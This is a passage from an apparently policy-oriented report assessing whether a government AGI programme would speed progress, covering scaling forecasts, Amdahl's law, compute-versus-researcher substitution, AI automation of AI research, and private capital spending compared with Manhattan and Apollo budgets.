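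A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up. Without any additional training, it scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available during a long task. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but the higher one may be more relevant to a government that wants to know what Astra can do with good supporting software.

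No one could have predicted this result from the early scores either. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

### What past curves leave out

Much of the progress behind these measures came from better methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out how the index works, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, using ten times as many chips would raise capability about as much as 15 months of improvement in methods. The estimate is uncertain because compute and methods improved together, and a statistical model can't cleanly separate their effects.

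Money can buy some of this progress too. Lourie and colleagues note that most of the cost of developing a model comes from experiments rather than the final training run. But the field-wide curves do not show how many of the better methods came from running more experiments, so they cannot settle how capital-intensive this progress is.

Even the amount of computing is difficult to measure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A planner who counted only computing capacity would have missed much of the growth in capacity for running agents.

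Training data may run short before chips do. If a government kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and only enlarged the model, the loss would fall by at most about 4% under the corrected formula, however much the government spent, because the term for limited text would not shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that developers always had fresh text, so their law doesn't directly cover models trained repeatedly on the same text.

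The recommended model size also depends on the kind of text used for training. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' methods recommended 40 billion parameters with one collection of web text and 73 billion with another. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a computer can check, which are scarcer than text. Khatri and colleagues added compute by training repeatedly on the same collection of about 53,000 problems.

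Each step also costs more than the last. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, if one 11% reduction in loss requires a $1 billion training run, the next requires $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion, at constant prices. Training runs would eventually become too expensive for any company, and later for any state. Company spending has already risen steeply. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about ninety times the earlier annual rate. Over that period, the index score of its best models rose by more than 40 points. Not all of that gain can be credited to spending, because methods also improved and much of the computing serves customers.

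The cost of using a given level of ability can fall quickly. On its general index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task. A government that waits may therefore pay far less for today's best level of ability, but the cost of being first to the next level keeps rising.

### What would count as evidence of readiness

The best evidence of predictable progress would be correct forecasts of a model's abilities, made by laboratories before the training run. A laboratory would give an outside body a sealed forecast stating the training compute, the method, the tasks and a 90% range for the score on each task. The tasks would have to be new to the model, and the supporting software would have to stay the same, because changing the software alone can move a score by 37 points.

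The run should use at least ten times the compute of the experiments behind the forecast, because a national programme would increase compute by that much. If about nine in ten of the results fell within their forecast ranges, and the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, planners would have much of what they need. The forecasts should also be more accurate than simply extending last year's trend. To find out what money alone buys, the laboratory could train a second model with the same data and methods but a tenth of the compute.

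Several results would count against readiness:

- Loss falls as predicted, but performance on the tasks does not follow.
- Performance levels off well below what the programme needs, and only a new method raises the ceiling.
- Nearly all the improvement comes from ideas that extra spending did not produce.
- The ranges are so wide that both success and failure fit inside them.

Khatri and colleagues' run comes closest to showing that computing buys predictable progress, but it covered only mathematics and a doubling of compute. Epoch's trend has continued across many subjects, but it doesn't isolate how much money contributed. On present evidence, a government could predict a larger model's loss fairly well and its score on a familiar kind of mathematics problem moderately well, but not whether the model could do a year of research.

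Learning from experience, which many researchers regard as a missing piece of AGI, would be a good subject for a sealed forecast. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, which tests this ability by having models play a complex board game and try to improve. So far they have struggled. If a laboratory correctly predicted how much ten times the compute would raise their scores, that would be better evidence for a large programme than several more points on the index.

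## Whether the work can be divided, tested quickly and automated

A larger budget shortens a project only if the people and machines it pays for can work at the same time. Three of Levin and Maas's criteria concern this: parallelism, feedback speed and capital intensiveness (how far money can buy progress). They affect one another. Parallel teams learn more slowly when tests are slow, and a shortage of good researchers can leave expensive machines idle. If AI systems could do the research, a government could make up for some of that shortage by buying computing power.

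### The arithmetic of dividing work

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the time a job takes when extra resources speed up only part of it:

time = T × ((1 − p) + p/N)

If a job would take time T with present resources, it takes T × ((1 − p) + p/N) when resources grow by a factor of N, where p is the share of the original time spent on work that teams can divide. With ten times the resources, a ten-year problem takes 10 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 5.5 years if half the work can be divided, and 10 × (0.1 + 0.09) = 1.9 years if nine tenths can.

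| Share of the work done in parallel | 10 times the resources | 100 times the resources | Unlimited resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.8 years | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5.0 years |
| 75% | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

This is only an illustration, because p is unknown for AI research, but it helps to interpret Levin and Maas's yardstick of 3.5 to 8 years for a sprint. With ten times the resources, a ten-year problem can be solved in 8 years if only 22% of the work is divisible, but matching the Manhattan Project's 3.5 years requires 72%. When half the work is divisible, going from ten to a hundred times the resources saves about five months. Staying at ten times the resources but finding a way to divide three quarters of the work saves more than two years.

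The law is too optimistic in assuming that ten teams do ten times the work of one. In practice, teams duplicate experiments and spend time coordinating. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) accounts for this with a penalty on parallel research. If ten times the effort produced only about 3.2 times the progress, the problem whose work is nine-tenths divisible would take 3.8 years instead of 1.9.

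It can also be too pessimistic, since managers sometimes overlap steps that would normally follow one another. Groves did this in 1942, when he skipped the pilot plants. Overlapping steps saves time but risks building the wrong thing.

### What can run side by side

Much of AI research is easy to divide among teams, which can run small experiments, prepare training data and write evaluations at the same time. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth the size of a leading model's training run, the computing power for one full-sized run is enough for a thousand such experiments.

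Most research computing already goes to work of this general kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. Some of this work was probably sequential, because researchers choose one experiment after seeing the results of another.

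An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have more experiments in mind than they have chips to run. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its model Astra for security reasons. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop. This is a good sign that the work can be done in parallel, though keeping chips in use doesn't guarantee that the research is valuable.

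Large training runs are harder to speed up. Each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips shorten a run only up to a point. Researchers also can't tell what to change in the next run until they have the finished model. Small experiments can't always replace large runs. A study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the scale of leading models. Some improvements are therefore worth much more in large models, and a programme that tested them only on small ones could wrongly discard them.

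Building data centres causes a different delay. A government can start several at once, but each one needs land first, then power and buildings, then chips.

Trials in the physical world may be slower still. Levin and Maas warn that a sub-problem requiring lengthy real-time training limits the speed of the whole project. If a robot must learn from a month of ordinary housework, testing it takes a month, and using a thousand robots would provide more data but take just as long. A simulation could run faster, if it is realistic enough. Testing whether a system still knows a procedure weeks later also takes weeks, unless evaluators find a way to speed up the test.

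*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this kind of delay in a model of AI development. An improvement raises research productivity only after developers have trained, evaluated and deployed a new system, and part of the gain may be lost in the process. A laboratory whose AI doubles the speed of coding may therefore wait months for a better system.

A programme can also try several approaches to one bottleneck in parallel, as with the four wartime methods of making explosive material. This improves the odds of success more than the speed. If four approaches to continual learning each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If all four depended on the same assumption about how models learn, they would all fail if it were wrong, and the chance that at least one worked would be much closer to 20%.

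### Can computing stand in for researchers?

A programme can order more chips more easily than it can find more first-rate scientists. The share of spending that goes to people is a rough measure of capital intensity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. The rest went to things that are easier to buy in bulk, though these may be of little use without the researchers.

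Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort, F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is computing for research, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the whole effort.

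Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and a government buys ten times the computing but can't hire anyone. With σ = 2, research effort rises 4.3 times. With σ = 0.5, it rises only 1.8 times, and no amount of computing would more than double it. Amdahl's law gives the same 1.8 times speed-up when half the work is divisible, because the two formulas are identical at σ = 0.5. If the government could increase both inputs tenfold, effort would rise tenfold whatever the value of σ, so substitution matters most when one input is scarce.

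Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The baseline estimate is σ = 2.58, which makes computing and research labour strong substitutes.

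Another model counts experiments instead of raw computing, on the assumption that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading AI models. Those models grew so fast that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as a company does when it can't replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

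The models give opposite results for the same purchases because they make different assumptions about what researchers are buying. The baseline model rests on better data. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the result, which should not have happened if the baseline model were right.

The other model relies on an assumption with very little support. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. They also had only 27 observations, and their headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff.

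*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a middle value of 1 for σ in its main model, then checked how other values changed the results. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. A planner should therefore budget for people and experiments together, and not count on a surplus of one to make up for a shortage of the other.

### How much of the research AI already does

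An automated researcher would change this calculation, because the same chips could supply both labour and experiments. The effect would depend heavily on which work it could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. Cheaper AI lets a laboratory run more copies on the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only people can do. As long as some tasks still need people, each extra copy helps less than the last.

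The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more code, and that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development done by AI. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so almost all the growth came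 between March and August.

Anthropic made this measurement itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% corresponded to 26% of a project's time, and Claude reduced that time to zero, a ten-year project would still take 7.4 years. The gain could be larger if Claude also sped up the work it shares with people, or smaller if the people supervising it became the bottleneck.

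OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern also relies on the company's own measurements, and its agents still needed frequent human help. But its usage figures suggest that its researchers find the agents worth paying for. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, whereas before June the agents had run for less total time than the people worked.

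An agent that runs for eight hours may achieve less than a person does in one, so these figures don't mean that OpenAI's research workforce has quadrupled. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledges that it also had much more computing power by then, which makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate.

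Staff give very different estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic researchers reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which was weak evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging their own gains. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated all of it.

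### Agents on open research questions

Agents do best on tasks that a computer can score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI reruns the code behind a published paper and confirms the results. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. A national programme will find it harder to predict how agents will perform on work where nobody can specify the right answer in advance.

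*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The researchers gave an agent each paper's central question without the findings. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, graphics chips and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

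The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the results were known, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

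Both agents also finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, although they could see the balance and had been told to use it, so a larger budget would not have helped them. On this evidence, spending on AI in mid-2026 could buy engineering work but not the judgement to drop a bad idea and find a better one.

The evidence is limited. Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers in five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions their own way, which could have biased them. But the faults were serious enough that bias probably did not decide the outcome. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software had similar problems. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

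Kirgis and colleagues are also unsure how much of the development of leading models depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a score that a computer can check. If it is mostly improving such scores, agents with poor research judgement could still do a large part of the work, and AI research would be more capital-intensive than these rejections suggest.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

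Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in computing or human staff. In their model, that happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- **Return to research:** how fast AI methods improve relative to the growth in research effort. They estimate about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
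- **Capability from better methods:** how far better methods raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate 6.5, which means that making training ten times more efficient adds about 15 points.
- **Research from capability:** how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

The product exceeds 1 if each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's researchers really became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required them to become roughly ten times as productive. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but seems to be strengthening.

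The conclusion is reasonable but sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues assume better methods make training three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Using that estimate in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. Other corrections go the opposite way. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold. A twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, would give only about 4% per point.

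The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training has two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely because AI will improve some parts of training more than others. They also think AI may accelerate at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without accelerating as much at others. A government that wanted AGI could then see large gains in efficiency but no progress on the abilities AI still lacked.

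A national programme doesn't need a self-sustaining loop, because an automated researcher that doubled each scientist's output would ease a shortage of talent. But the best available estimate, though uncertain, does not yet support relying on the loop to complete the work.

### Measurements that are still missing

Outside organisations have begun to examine research inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Access may therefore not be enough without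 experiments designed to give clearer answers.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor figures such as its automation index. This would be a clear improvement, especially if other laboratories used the same scale and let the evaluators choose which work to examine.

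Several of the figures that a government would need are still not public:

- **Spending on AI labour:** Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research budgets goes to running AI for research.
- **The effect of a better model:** a randomised trial would give similar research teams models of different ability and compare their results. Existing surveys record only how much faster people think they work.
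- **Substitution between people and computing:** a laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. As this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour in the experiment.
- **Performance on open questions:** evaluators would need to repeat Kirgis and colleagues' test with dozens of unpublished papers and current models, and include human-written papers so that graders did not know which were which.

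Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper survey, which a government could run before committing any large sum. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and twice both. If most of them said that doubling either alone would achieve little, the programme would have to expand both together. If even doubling both would barely help, the work is probably held up by a slow test or a missing idea, and the government would do better to find out which before it spent more.

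## What a government programme would add to private spending

A field can be ready for a large increase in resources even when a government programme would add little. Suppose ten times the present spending would allow a goal to be reached in 2030 instead of 2036. If companies are already making that increase, a government programme that duplicates their work would not bring the date forward. A programme adds even less if it displaces private work.

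Nearly all the spending on the atomic bomb and the Moon landing was additional to what private firms would have spent. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, points out that the government was the customer for both. She contrasts them with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, whose results had to appeal to private buyers. Over 35 years, that research cost more than Apollo, and people have generally thought it less successful. Advanced AI already has private customers, so in this respect it is closer to energy research than to the bomb.

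### Epoch's estimate of a national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho calculated how large a training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if it spent as heavily as it once did on its most famous projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which they put at about $122 billion a year today. They give NASA's share at the peak of Apollo as 0.8%, or about $244 billion. They used the larger sum and made these assumptions:

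1. Chips take 80% of the budget, about $195 billion a year.
2. The government buys chips for three years. Each year a dollar buys 30% more computing, so the purchases add up to 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or about four times the first year's.
3. In the first year, a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys 22 billion operations per second.
4. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical speed.
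5. The chips calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles their speed.

Multiplying these together gives the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP):

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho also made an estimate from Nvidia's sales. If revenue kept growing on trend and the American share stayed the same, the United States would have chips equivalent to 27 million H100s. Using them all for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the compute of Grok 3, the largest known training run when they wrote, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

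The second method involves no new money. Private buyers were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on this hardware, nearly as much as the Apollo-sized budget. So even in 2025, the estimate described what a government could do by gathering existing and expected chips into one project.

The gain of about two years comes from comparing this run with the trend. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold each year, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years. Starting from Grok 3 in early 2025, companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2029 without a national project.

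Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They thought this was manageable because developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027.

Their power figure now looks too low. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, for chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 30 gigawatts. Chips are becoming more efficient, but even if the project's chips used half as much power for the same computing, they would need about 15 gigawatts. Part of the gap may be the difference between average power use and the capacity a data centre must have available. Still, a government planning to do the whole run in one place should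 not assume that the gas plants due in 2027 would be enough.

Berg and Ho list other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might prompt a government to launch the project, but it could also cut off much of the chip supply. They did not model how far a sudden rise in demand would push up prices. They also cite GPT-4.5, whose training took longer and needed much more human effort than OpenAI expected, as a sign that a jump in scale takes time as well as chips. A larger run also does not guarantee a correspondingly more capable model, because scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its abilities.

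### Why estimates of Apollo's share differ

Levin and Maas put peak spending on both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about 0.4% of GDP. They took their figures from Stine, who counted only the Apollo programme. Berg and Ho counted all of NASA's spending, including work unrelated to the Moon. In fiscal 1966, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion.

This explains only part of the difference. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, NASA's whole budget was about 0.6%, which is still below Berg and Ho's 0.8%. Analysts also disagree about which activities belonged to Apollo. Stine puts the total cost at $19.4 billion, while The Planetary Society puts it at $25.8 billion.

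The disagreement has a fairly small effect on the forecast. Halving the budget to 0.4% of GDP would halve the training run, and the largest run doubles every six months at fourfold annual growth. A programme the size of the Manhattan Project would therefore be about half a year behind one the size of NASA under Apollo.

### What companies spend in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. By the end of October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined guidance at $720–740 billion. Meta alone expected to spend $135–145 billion.

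| Spending | Per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at Apollo's peak, scaled to today (Berg and Ho) | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 0.4–0.5% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| The four companies together, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
| All AI capital spending worldwide, 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion | 3% |

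The shares use the GDP that Berg and Ho's figures imply, about $30.5 trillion, except the last, which is Epoch AI's own estimate.

Spending may rise much further. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres that year. SpaceX alone would then exceed Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget. However, the figure is more than three times the company's plan for 2026 and needs confirming.

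Capital spending is a poor measure of how much companies spend on reaching AGI. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that most of the four companies' spending goes to AI, but that includes cloud services for other businesses and the computing that runs existing models for customers. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. It also raised its spending forecast earlier in the year partly because component prices had risen, so its computing capacity will grow more slowly than its spending.

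Even if only a quarter of the four companies' total spending went to developing leading models, that would be about $180 billion, 50% more than the scaled Manhattan budget. A government could match that sum, but it would be one of several large spenders.

This breaks Levin and Maas's definition of a sprint as a project that has 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones and is beyond private means. The two conditions were compatible in 2020, when no AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding and 0.4% of GDP was about $80 billion.

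By 2026, a programme with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP could no longer outspend OpenAI tenfold on computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year. Ten times that is $500 billion, about four times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, and a hundred times is $5 trillion, a sixth of the American economy. A programme that took 0.4% of GDP would have less than two and a half times OpenAI's computing budget.

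Scale is now better measured by comparing the computing one project controls with that of the largest private developer. A national project could still stand out by this measure, because private computing is spread across rival laboratories, experiments and customers.

### What pooling would gain

Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers had less than half of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Anthropic a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind probably had a little under 2 million, slightly less than half of its parent company's total. The share held by Meta's AI laboratory is the hardest to estimate, but if it had half of Meta's capacity, that would be about a million.

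Together that makes roughly 6 million out of a world total of 16 million. Giving it all to one project would provide about three and a half times as much computing as OpenAI had. OpenAI's computing had been growing about fourfold each year, so pooling would gain around eleven months. This is close to Berg and Ho's estimate of about a year from consolidation alone.

A government could go further and take computing from cloud customers, video generators, drug researchers and advertisers. The world's entire supply is about nine times OpenAI's computing, and using it all would give a gain of roughly 19 months. But no government controls all those chips, and businesses depend on them.

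Pooled chips would also be hard to use as one machine. Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and these are in different places. Engineers would have to adapt the training software to each kind, or the programme would have to divide its work among them and lose some of the benefit of pooling.

Companies already pool some computing through ordinary contracts. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The largest developers will probably take a growing share of the world's computing anyway. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry. They double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. By then, other companies would have little computing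 left for a government to take, and pooling would mostly mean merging OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's plans show how quickly the gap could close. It expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and if computing per watt improves by 40% a year, as Berg and Ho assume for new chips, OpenAI alone would have roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of that year. That is about three quarters of their figure for the national project at the same date.

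The largest training run is further behind. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, but if the largest run has grown fourfold or fivefold a year since Grok 3, it would reach about 4 to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026. Berg and Ho's run would be 30 to 50 times larger. OpenAI would not stop serving customers for 100 days to close that gap, because those customers help to pay for the chips. A government's clearest advantage in computing is that it could order such a run. However, it would have to cover the companies' lost income, and they might buy fewer chips the following year.

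### Permits, power and patience

Berg and Ho's first calculation assumes three years of purchases by the end of 2027. A programme that began buying in January 2027 would have made only one year of purchases by then. With the same annual budget, and if prices had improved as Berg and Ho expected, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on its own chips, a quarter of the headline figure.

It would also have to wait for some of what it ordered. In an analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing adds about a year between planning a project and putting it to use. The constraint changes as spending grows:

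| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time | Ready if begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million–$1 billion | About 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years | 2028 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 2029 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years | Early 2029 |
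| Building an advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years | 2031 |

These figures are rough, and Epoch acknowledges that the delay from each tenfold increase could be much shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Epoch also expected longer lead times to slow the growth of computing soon, but that has not obviously happened. It extrapolated from growth of about 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's spending, whereas Brockman's $50 billion is roughly triple what OpenAI spent in 2025.

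However, supply is showing signs of strain. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first few months of 2026. When chips are scarce, a government that spends another $122 billion will mainly raise prices and divert deliveries from other buyers, at least until factories expand.

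A government could help more by removing delays that money can't. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. A government could shorten them, or begin the paperwork before anyone had raised the money. Under the Defense Production Act, it could move orders for power equipment to the front of the queue, much as the Manhattan Project did with its top priority rating. Berg and Ho also suggest diverting electricity from nearby plants. Bringing the planned site at Homer City in Pennsylvania up to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 6% of the state's generating capacity, while bringing it up to 15 gigawatts would take more than a fifth and surely have a noticeable effect on residents.

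Much of the equipment for advanced chip factories comes from ASML, a Dutch company, and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The American government can demand priority for its orders at home, but it can't compel ASML to deliver faster.

A government could also commit to several increases in computing at once, without waiting to see the returns from each. Epoch expects private investors to proceed in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before continuing. A government would avoid those pauses, but it would take on the risk the investors were avoiding, that the later increases turn out to be worthless.

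This advantage is likely to matter more if private money runs short. The four companies' combined free cash flow, what remains after operating costs and investment, fell by 70% to $62 billion in the year to September, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch calculates that once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI computing, keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Spending that only doubled each year would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $4 trillion in 2029, about 13% of today's US GDP. A government could replace investors who withdrew, but it could not sustain that growth for long either.

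### Security, secret work and neglected research

A state can vet staff, guard buildings and use its intelligence services to look for spies more thoroughly than a company can. This would help keep the finished model from a rival. If a foreign government can copy the model within weeks, a year's lead is worth very little. The extra security would not make AGI arrive sooner, and it might delay it, because some researchers would fail the checks and the rest would share results less freely. A government could also get some of this protection without running its own programme, by helping private laboratories with security.

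Access to classified work is a more limited advantage. Intelligence reports and weapons-test data could make a model more useful to the armed forces, but a government could share them with cleared staff at a private company. Such data seem unlikely to help a model keep learning after training or drop a bad research idea. They are therefore a stronger argument for a defence programme than for a push towards AGI.

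Public money is least likely to displace private work when it pays for research that companies neglect. A company has little reason to fund results that would help its rivals just as much. Examples include a trial of how far computing can replace researchers, or an approach to learning that would take fifteen years to pay off. Many such projects would need only the first kind of purchase in Epoch's table, tens of thousands of chips that could arrive within about six months. A billion dollars would be less than 1% of a Manhattan-sized annual budget.

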